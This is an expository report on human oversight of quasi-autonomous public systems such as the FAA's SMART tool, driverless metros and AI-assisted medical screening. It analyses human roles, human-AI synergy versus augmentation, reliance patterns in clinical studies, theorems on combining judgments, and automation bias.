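# Human oversight of quasi-autonomous government systems in transport, air traffic control and public health

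## Who does what in a quasi-autonomous public system

In a quasi-autonomous system, software makes or carries out many decisions without waiting for a person, but people keep some power to direct, check or stop it. Governments run such systems themselves or license companies to run them. On a driverless metro line, software drives the trains while control-room staff watch the line and can halt it. In some breast screening programmes, software scores each X-ray for signs of cancer and radiologists decide some or all of the cases. In air traffic control, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a planning program named SMART, which draws on about 200 data streams to make suggestions about schedules and routes. FAA staff review every suggestion and local managers may accept or decline it, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. SMART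 is a borderline case because it carries out nothing itself. The FAA began with the Washington area in September 2026 and by November was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en route centers, as Pope reported in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026).

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person monitor, correct, override or stop an automated system. Officials and companies usually promise it as a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers several different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the person had to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons they had to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning they gave feedback for training the model. A promise to keep someone in the loop therefore doesn't specify what that person does or whether their involvement improves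 the service.

### Four functions that software can take over

Automation seldom replaces a whole job at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate separately:

- Gathering information: a radar tracks aircraft, a scanner takes an X-ray, a laboratory reports its test results.
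- Analysing it: software estimates where two aircraft will be in ten minutes, or how likely a shadow on an image is to be a tumour.
- Choosing an action: someone or something settles on a new route, an emergency stop, or a second appointment for a patient.
- Carrying it out: the order goes to the pilot, the brakes close, the letter goes out.

Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can automate some functions more than others. The driverless metro automates all four. SMART automates the gathering and analysis, proposes a choice, and leaves people to carry it out. Some software waits until a person approves its proposal, while other software goes ahead unless a person objects within a set time. The screen and the operator may look the same in both cases, but if the operator is distracted, only the second kind of software will act.

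An older method of dividing work also came out of air traffic control. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed the tasks that people do well and those that machines do well, and designers have assigned tasks from such lists ever since. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats these systems, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this habit a trap for regulators. They concede that the lists contain some truth, since machines are quick and consistent and people cope better with cases that nobody foresaw. But a person and a machine working together form a new system that can fail in new ways. For example, a human reviewer can delay the machine, or have no time to think because the machine works so fast. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A train driver who moves to a control room stops driving and instead spends hours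 watching, which people are known to do poorly.

### Six roles for the person

In transport, air traffic control and public health, people mostly hold one of six roles. We cannot identify the job left to them only from the functions the software performs.

- Deciding on advice. The machine recommends and nothing happens until a person accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. A traffic manager looking at a proposed reroute has this role.
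- Watching and taking over. The machine acts continuously and the person steps in when something goes wrong, as in the metro control room. The passing of control from machine to person while the system is running is a takeover.
- Being overruled in an emergency. The person is in charge until a dangerous moment, when the machine acts by itself or its instruction takes precedence. Train protection equipment that brakes after a driver passes a stop signal works this way.
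- Answering calls for help. The machine runs alone until it meets a situation that it cannot resolve, and then it contacts a person, as when a driverless taxi in front of a blocked road sends a request to a remote worker.
- Receiving the cases the machine passes on. Under a rule of deferral, the machine settles some cases itself and sends the others to a person. A screening programme might let software clear the least suspicious images and give radiologists the rest.
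- Setting the policy it follows. Here the person handles no single case. Officials decide how suspicious an image must be before the programme recalls a patient, or in what weather and on which streets a taxi may drive. Such stated conditions of approved use form the system's operational design domain.

Someone who answers a call has much less time to respond than someone who receives a referred case. The call comes during an operation, perhaps with a passenger in the car, whereas a referred X-ray can wait until the morning.

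The literature often uses a coarser classification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall results). According to the paper, approval turns into rubber-stamping when cases come quickly, monitoring depends on vigilance, which decays, and people who review overall results see harm to an individual late. The three positions correspond well enough to deciding on advice, watching, and setting policy, but they fit the other roles poorly. A remote worker or a radiologist with a queue of referrals can be alert and still never see the case that went wrong, because the machine did not recognise it as difficult and so did not refer it. When a train protection system overrules a driver, the driver is briefly outside the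 loop by design.

Most services combine several roles. The same book recommends arranging them by stakes: people set policy for the system as a whole, monitor its daily running, and approve each decision that is above some value or about vulnerable people.

### Person alone, machine alone, both together

To find out whether the person improves the system, an evaluator needs to measure how well the person performs alone, how well the machine performs alone, and how well they perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these measurements to distinguish synergy from augmentation. Synergy means that the combination performs better than either does alone. Augmentation means that it performs better than the person alone, though perhaps worse than the machine alone.

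Some researchers use the word complementarity for synergy. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual definition in terms of loss, a number that grows with the errors made. If L stands for loss, synergy requires

L(both) < min(L(person), L(machine)),

whereas augmentation requires only L(both) < L(person).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both results. The experimenters changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a large gain but still four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are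 also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Which of the two standards a government should apply depends on its alternatives. If law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine, the realistic comparison is with a person working alone, so augmentation is enough. If the machine could lawfully run alone, a combination that falls short of synergy loses some performance, and the government needs another reason to keep it.

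### Misses and false alarms

The percentages for birds and hotel reviews combine two kinds of mistake. A miss is a failure to flag something that is there, such as a tumour or two aircraft on converging paths, and a false alarm is a flag for something that is not there. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag.

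Suppose that a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The figures below are invented.

| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 20 | 495 | 80% | 95% |
| Machine alone | 85 | 15 | 990 | 85% | 90% |
| Both together | 90 | 10 | 693 | 90% | 93% |

The combination shows synergy when measured by sensitivity, but not even augmentation when measured by accuracy, since the person alone is right in about 95% of cases and the combination in about 93%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a programme that told all 10,000 people they were healthy would be right 99% of the time while missing everyone who was ill.

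The choice between the person alone and the combination depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one miss counts for as much as w false alarms, the person alone has a loss of 20w + 495 and the combination has a loss of 10w + 693. The combination is better when 10w exceeds 198, that is, when a miss is at least about twenty times as bad as a false alarm. It beats the machine alone whatever the value of w. Neither the radiologist nor the software can supply w, so whoever makes the policy must set it. They face this choice again each time someone adjusts the system because, as Crootof and colleagues note, a setting that catches more true cases will typically raise more false alarms too.

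Published figures often leave out part of this table. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program named MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires, charged them and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues report, found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. Review seems to have helped a great deal, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The figures also leave out missed fraud and include no baseline for caseworkers without the software. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, although many of the accusations a person had reviewed were also wrong.

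One reason reviewers let errors through is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what the machine did not flag. In screening, a radiologist can recall a healthy patient because the software marked a spot, or miss a tumour because the software marked nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they distrust the machine. Automation bias is probably the bigger problem for oversight, because it makes reviewers fail when the machine is wrong, which is when the agency needs them.

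### What the oversight is for

Governments keep people in these systems only partly to improve performance. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers may have, including correcting errors, providing a backup when the machine breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of those it affects, and having someone to hold liable. The list also includes less noble reasons, such as protecting jobs or showing that something has been done. They add that nobody can assess whether adding a person has worked unless lawmakers state what that person is there to do. In the public systems considered here, most of these reasons fall under four aims: fewer errors on average, protection against rare disasters, someone to answer for the outcome, and public acceptance.

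The three baselines measure average errors, so they are a poor guide to disasters, which hardly ever occur in a trial. If a failure occurs once in ten million journeys, a trial of 100,000 journeys has about a 1% chance of including one. A person who makes ordinary results slightly worse may therefore still be worth keeping as a safeguard. A trial can measure how much worse the ordinary results are, but it will rarely show whether the person would prevent a disaster. Staff who do well in daily work may be of no use in an emergency, particularly if automation has left them out of practice.

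Accountability for the outcome is a separate matter. It is fair to hold a person responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to decide otherwise. Without these, the operator becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish named a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and so protecting the technology and the people who designed or bought it. When two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system, and training materials that did not adequately describe that system. The pilots were in the loop, but they lacked knowledge that might have helped them prevent the crashes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the person in the loop often cannot control such failures, and that the law should stop making that person a scapegoat.

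The mere presence of a person can win public acceptance. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although Crootof and colleagues point out that the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what decided. Politicians act as if human presence matters. At the launch of SMART, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy promised that a human would always manage American airspace, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that such assurances comfort the public without specifying what the human does, and may help an agency escape accountability for a flawed system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective only to the extent that it reduces risk. By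 that standard, a reviewer who approves every decision is not providing effective oversight, even if their presence reassures the public and benefits the agency that set up the arrangement.

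## When a person and a machine can together beat the better of the two

We can tell from three accuracy figures whether a combination achieved synergy, but to learn why, we have to look at individual cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) codes each case with three digits, which stand for the person's own judgment, the machine's answer and the final decision, in that order. Each digit is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In a case coded 101, the person was right, the machine was wrong, and the final decision was right.

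The eight possible codes are called reliance patterns. The table gives their counts in two of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues re-examined. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from 504 video clips with help from a real AI tool. Each clinician answered alone, saw the machine's answer, and then made the final decision.

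| Pattern | Person | Machine | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
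| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

### The conditions for synergy

Human correction means that the person is right more often than not when the final decision sides with them against the machine. This holds when P(101) > P(010), where P is the share of all cases with that pattern. Algorithmic correction means that the machine is right more often than not when the final decision sides with it against the person, which holds when P(011) > P(100).

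Suppose that whenever the person and the machine agree, the final decision is the answer they agree on. Theorem 1 of the paper states that synergy then occurs if and only if both corrections hold. Theorem 4 drops the supposition. It states that synergy occurs if and only if

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001) and

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001).

The proof is a subtraction. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Taking the machine's accuracy from that of the final decision leaves

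P(001) + P(101) − P(010) − P(110),

which is positive exactly when the first inequality holds. Taking away the person's accuracy instead leaves P(001) + P(011) − P(100) − P(110), which gives the second inequality. If the final decision never departs from a shared answer, P(001) and P(110) are both zero and the inequalities shrink to the two corrections, so Theorem 1 follows as well.

If an agency's machine is more accurate than its staff, and the final decision keeps any answer the two agree on, human correction alone is enough for synergy. Algorithmic correction then follows from the machine's higher accuracy, so the agency only needs to check whether staff were right in most of the cases where they overrode the machine.

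### Two clinical examples

In the MRI study, the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the machine 80%, and the final decision 77%. The final decision followed the radiologist against the machine 440 times and was wrong in 238 of those cases and right in 202, so human correction did more harm than good. When it followed the machine against the radiologist, it was right in 46 cases and wrong in 21. Overall, the final decisions included 15 more right answers than the radiologists gave alone, but 46 fewer than the machine gave. The combination therefore achieved augmentation, by beating the radiologists, but not synergy, which would have required beating the machine as well. The radiologists would have done better by always accepting the machine's answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies achieve augmentation mainly because the AI was already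 more accurate than people.

In the colorectal study, the endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, the tool 73%, and the final decision 80%. When the two disagreed, the final decision was right more often than wrong both when it followed the endoscopist (954 times to 251) and when it followed the tool (827 to 540). The endoscopists also changed some answers that the tool had agreed with, for the better in 245 cases and for the worse in 173. Some of their improvement may come from taking a second look, since the tool's answer gave them no reason to change their minds in those 245 cases.

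The two groups differed most in how selectively they overrode the machine. When the radiologists disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 91% of the time if they were right and 84% of the time if they were wrong. The endoscopists kept theirs 64% of the time if they were right and 23% if they were wrong.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that it was the exception. In one of the other two successes, a study of spinal X-rays, accuracy was about nine points higher than the better party's. The orthopaedists rejected a correct shared answer more often (16 times) than an incorrect one (10 times), but corrections in both directions made up for this. In the other, a study of ulcerative colitis, the gain was about 1.5 points. Clinicians rejected the machine's correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times, but they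 made up for this by catching many of its errors.

These results are illustrations, not a controlled test. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and only one of those five showed synergy, while both studies with a real tool did. Seven studies are too few to tell whether using a real tool matters. Some totals also don't match the described samples. For example, 12 radiologists each reading 120 scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the MRI counts total 1,548.

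### The dominance trap

The machine was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies without synergy and less accurate in all three with it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine can discourage people from correcting it.

Their own counts fit a different explanation better. In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in between 68% and 87% of disagreements, so they seem to have overridden the machine too often. A little algebra shows why a stronger machine makes this costly. Among the disagreements, let R be the number in which the person is right and W the number in which the machine is right. Let r and w be the shares of each in which the final decision keeps the person's answer. Human correction requires rR > wW, or

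r/w > W/R.

As the machine improves relative to the person, W/R rises, and the person has to be more selective to pass the test. In the MRI study, W/R was 1.27 and the radiologists' selectivity was only 1.08, so they failed. In the colorectal study, W/R was 0.72, so endoscopists would have passed even if they had ignored the tool at random half the time. Their selectivity was 2.7.

People may still stop correcting a strong machine after years of working with it, but these studies offer little sign of that, which affects the choice of remedy. Campagner and colleagues recommend asking people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's, but all seven studies did this, and in four of them the person and machine together still failed to beat the better of the two. They also suggest training staff on examples of the machine's errors, which looks more promising because it could help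 people tell good overrides from bad ones.

### Why the two must err on different cases

If the person and the machine are wrong about the same cases, neither can correct the other. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks sorted the same 4,800 images. A statistical model combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, and estimated how closely their confidence rose and fell together. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and about 0.4 for a person and a network.

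A network could improve a person's answers more than a second person could, even when the network was less accurate than the person, because its errors overlapped less with the person's. This held only if the gap in accuracy was fairly small. On the most distorted images, the person and network together were right 64% of the time when the model combining their answers used only those answers, and 75% when it also used both parties' confidence and their usual mistakes in each category. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports a similar result on two forecasting benchmarks, where people and language models together beat either alone when their confidence was well calibrated and their errors differed.

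Applying this to public services requires caution for two reasons. Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a mixed pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which differs from synergy. That comparison suits a screening programme that already has two radiologists read each image and is considering replacing one. The theoretical analysis by Steyvers and colleagues also assumes that the accuracies and correlations are known, as *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, but an agency would have to estimate them from its own records.

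Making different errors is also not enough to produce synergy. In the MRI study, the radiologist and the machine were both wrong in 83 cases, close to the 73 we would expect if their errors were unrelated. In the colorectal study, they were both wrong in 1,371 cases, about twice as many as we would expect by chance, but only that study showed synergy. Someone who always sided with whichever was right would have scored 95% in the MRI study, where the radiologists scored 77%, and 87% in the colorectal study, where the actual score was 80%. The MRI study had more room for improvement, but the radiologists achieved little of it.

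*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* uses as its benchmark a perfect chooser, which always picks the better of the two answers. An arrangement that only selects one of the two answers cannot show synergy, because it can at best equal this benchmark. The benchmark shows how much human reviewers could improve, but it is too strict a test for a government deciding whether to keep them.

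### What a fixed rule cannot do

An agency might prefer to fix in advance how much weight the person and the machine each get, so that the result doesn't depend on the judgment of individual staff. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that in their model a constant weighting can never beat the better of the two. They sort cases into kinds, give the person and the machine a loss on each kind, and assume that the combined loss on each kind lies between the two. If the person has weight w on every kind of case, and H and A are the average losses of the person and the machine, the combined average loss is wH + (1 − w)A. This lies between H and A, so it can't be lower than both.

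The weight given to the person and to the machine has to change with the kind of case. In one example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is the average error in grades. Half of the cases are of one kind and half of the other.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
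| Kind 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combination beats the algorithm because the doctor has more influence where the doctor is better. If we swap the two weights, the combined loss rises to 0.80, which is worse than either alone. Synergy is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It is still possible when both do poorly on the same kind, such as blurred images, as long as each is better than the other on some kind of case.

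The limit on constant weights does not cover every kind of averaging. *Tree-Based Formalization* shows that a weighted average of numerical forecasts can beat both the person and the machine. If a health official expects 900 hospital admissions, a model predicts 1,100, and 1,000 patients arrive, the errors cancel and the simple average is exactly right. Donahue and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the combined loss lies between the person's loss and the machine's.

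For yes-or-no decisions, an agency could try a more flexible rule that considers how sure each party is about each case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this comes with no guarantee either. They assume that both parties are calibrated, so that, for example, 60% of the cases to which a party gives a 60% chance turn out positive. Any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no will sometimes be less accurate than both parties, unless it in effect always follows the same one. The theorem covers rules that use both parties' probabilities for each case, so it is broader than Campagner and colleagues' description of it as a limit on rules that use only overall accuracy.

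The method of their proof produces examples like this one, with 34 imaginary patients:

| Patients | Person's estimate of illness | Machine's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | ill |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | ill |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | healthy |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | healthy |
| 12 | 20% | 0% | healthy |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | healthy |

Both parties are calibrated. The person gives a 60% chance to five patients, three of whom are ill, and a 20% chance to fifteen, three of whom are ill. If either party alone flags everyone above 50%, it makes five mistakes. If the programme averages the two estimates, no patient scores above 40%, so it flags nobody and misses all six patients who are ill. Trusting whichever party is more confident has the same result, because 20% is further from an even chance than 60% is.

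A programme that had recorded both sets of estimates alongside the outcomes would notice that 60% from one party and 20% from the other always meant illness, and could then find all six. The main remedy Peng and colleagues identify is to collect such joint records and learn from them which party to trust on which cases, as systems built for deferral do. Independent errors can also help, but nobody can guarantee them. The theorem allows one exception without joint records, in which one party makes every decision except where the other is completely certain. This would suit a person whose only job is to catch obvious mistakes.

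### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of such an obvious mistake. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely overrule it. The encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl* explains that the broken leg is an objective fact that strongly predicts he will stay at home, and that the formula did not include it. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have information this clear.

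People tend to see exceptions to a machine's predictions where there are none. The website CogSci Summaries quotes a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'." The radiologists in the MRI study seem to have done the same, making 238 bad overrides and 202 good ones.

To overrule a machine safely, a person needs to know a relevant fact, know that the machine has not taken it into account, and know roughly how it changes the answer. If a traffic manager learns by telephone that a runway is about to close, and the planning software still treats it as open, the manager has good reason to reject the proposed schedule. But if the software already accounts for the closure, the manager may correct for it a second time and make the schedule worse. Staff therefore need to know which data the software uses. A manager who has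 studied the same data as the software and merely feels that a plan looks tight has much weaker grounds for overriding it.

### What the accuracy conditions leave out

Synergy can only be measured once the right answers are known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that someone facing a new case therefore cannot use it to decide whether to trust the machine. Synergy is also relative, so a poor reviewer and a poor machine can achieve it and still perform badly.

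The measure also leaves out how long a decision takes. The clinicians in the seven studies each answered twice, once before and once after seeing the machine's answer. A controller with two aircraft on converging paths may not have time to form an independent judgment, so there would be no first answer to record. Even when there is time, Ferrario and colleagues argue, the benefit may not justify the extra effort of monitoring and deliberation.

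The conditions also don't distinguish between serious and minor errors. Compared with the machine alone, the radiologists in the MRI study corrected 203 errors and introduced 249. If the errors they corrected were on average more than about 23% more harmful than those they introduced, they reduced the total harm even though they lowered accuracy. Harm may also fall unevenly. Donahue and colleagues prove that in their model synergy always leaves at least one kind of case no better off than with the person alone. In their example, the error on the second kind of case rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If those cases were mostly patients from one ethnic group, the programme would be improving its average by doing worse for them.

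Finally, the conditions are of little use for rare disasters, which trials seldom capture. An air traffic service has almost no collisions on record, so it cannot learn from joint records when its controllers are right to overrule a machine. Near misses and simulator exercises can supply some evidence. Beyond that, the service has to reason as in the broken-leg case, by asking what a controller would know in such an emergency that the machine would not, and whether the controller would have time to use it.

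## The machine advises and a person decides

In the most common arrangement, software recommends a decision and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. The person sees the case and the recommendation, and sometimes also a confidence score or an explanation of how the software reached its answer. The FAA's SMART tool works this way, as did the tools in the seven clinical studies. The largest body of evidence comes from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people made the final decision with more than 95% of the systems.

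### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well the person did alone, the machine did alone, and the two did together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many tested several versions of a task or tool, so there were 370 results in total.

Some experiments measured accuracy, others errors or quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

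g = (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from one participant to another. If accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The baseline is the better of the two parties for synergy and the person alone for augmentation.

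| Comparison | Results | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all results | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all results | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people with advice did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone. The results varied widely. Of the 315 results that measured accuracy on a decision task, 140 were above the synergy baseline and 175 below it. The augmentation figure may be too high, because statistical tests suggested that researchers publish more readily when AI has helped people. The same tests showed no sign of this bias for synergy.

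The combination succeeded where people were better and failed where the machine was. This may be partly because skilled people are better at judging when to trust the machine, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but arithmetic explains much of the difference. To count as synergy, the combination has to beat whichever of the two does better alone. If that is the person, any improvement on their own performance is enough, but if it is the machine, the person has to improve by more than the gap between them.

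In the two tasks described earlier, the AI's help improved people's accuracy by 14 points on fake hotel reviews and by nine on birds. Only the bird task counts as synergy, because people started eight points ahead of the AI on it and 18 points behind on the reviews. The full set of results has the same pattern. Augmentation was 0.74 where the machine was better and 0.40 where the person was better, but the larger gain still left people behind the machine. An agency whose software outperforms its staff should therefore expect the software's advice to improve staff decisions but leave them worse than the software's own.

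Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second average is based on 34 results, and its confidence interval includes zero. Recalling a patient, rerouting a flight and closing a road are all choices among options, so −0.27 is the relevant figure for most public services.

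Only three experiments divided the work in advance instead of having the person and the machine both decide the whole case. In one, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists corrected the software's analysis of a patient's features, and the software then made the assessment. The resulting assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the software alone. The person advised and the machine decided, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work helps in general.

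### Old machines and newer ones

The AI systems in the meta-analysis are old. The experiments had all appeared by mid-2023, before most agencies could have used a capable language model, and 65 of the 370 results came from a simulated AI. Average synergy was −0.59 with simple statistical models and −0.02 with deep learning, the kind of AI behind modern image recognition. It also rose from −0.56 among papers from 2020 to 0.11 among those from 2023, though the interval for 2023 runs from −0.21 to 0.44. Vaccaro and colleagues see possible progress but call it slow. Better machines do not necessarily produce more synergy, because they give better advice but are also harder for a person and machine together to outperform.

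*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed the stock of a product, a task much like that of a health agency ordering vaccine doses. In each period they chose how much to order before they knew the demand, and some orders arrived late or never. They received advice either from a standard formula or from a language model that was given the formula's answer, a description of the product and the calendar. The score below measures profit, scaled to allow comparison between products.

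| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model alone, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues found that people advised by a language model did better than the model alone, and that they stepped in at the right moments, such as when the model failed to notice that an order had been lost. Occasional human guidance did not help. This should concern any agency that plans to move its staff from deciding cases to setting general strategy.

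The experiment doesn't quite establish synergy, because nobody played without advice to provide a baseline for a person alone, although people with the formula's help scored well below 0.534. The task also suited human learning, because participants saw demand and deliveries after every order and could soon tell whether they had been right to overrule the model. Few of the older experiments gave people that chance.

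### Explanations, confidence scores and feedback

Designers often try to improve human review by showing people an explanation of the machine's answer or a confidence score. In the meta-analysis, synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It averaged −0.12 with confidence scores and −0.29 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to these features.

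Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reply that most of the experiments gave people no way to learn from what they saw. They went through the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning that someone told them the right answer after they had decided. Only ten papers included it, and they supplied 98 of the 370 results. The August 2026 version of the re-analysis gives these estimates for synergy:

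| Condition | Results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among studies with explanations, feedback was associated with a 0.60 increase in synergy, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.94. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

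The proposed reason is that people can learn from an explanation only if they find out when the machine was wrong. Suppose software explains why it flagged an X-ray by highlighting an area. A radiologist who later learns the diagnoses may notice that highlights near the edge of the image are usually false alarms. Without the diagnoses, the highlights may only make the software's wrong answers more convincing.

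The evidence for this is weak. It is correlational, because none of the 74 papers tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Studies with feedback may therefore differ from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only a few papers, and their interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues also list 142 results with explanations, while the re-analysis has 172. The negative result for explanations without feedback is better supported than the positive result for explanations with feedback.

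Some evidence also suggests that practice is not enough. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded each decision in order, and found that people learned to accept a better machine's advice only where the task gave them informative signals.

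Public services differ greatly in how soon and how fully staff learn the results of their decisions. A traffic manager sees within hours whether a delay has cleared. A radiologist who recalls a healthy patient learns of the false alarm after further tests, but may not hear about a missed tumour for years, if at all. Staff who hear only about false alarms could learn to dismiss the software's warnings too readily. Even quick feedback is incomplete, because a traffic manager who rejects a proposed route never sees what would have happened on it. An agency that wants its staff to learn has to collect the outcomes they don't see and report them to the people who made the decisions.

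### Professionals and selective adherence

Besides automation bias, people may show selective adherence, accepting advice when it matches what they already believe and ignoring it otherwise. In a public service, this could be worse than general overreliance because it would fall hardest on groups that face both prejudice from staff and bias in the data.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both tendencies in experiments on public-sector decisions. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This tests automation bias more narrowly than the definition used here, since people could follow wrong advice from both. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants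 followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

In an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), 124 police officers trusted a mock algorithm's recommendations more when these confirmed their own professional judgment. This is sometimes reasonable, because an officer with good judgment should be suspicious of advice that contradicts it. But if the officer and the algorithm are both wrong, their agreement makes the officer more confident in the mistake.

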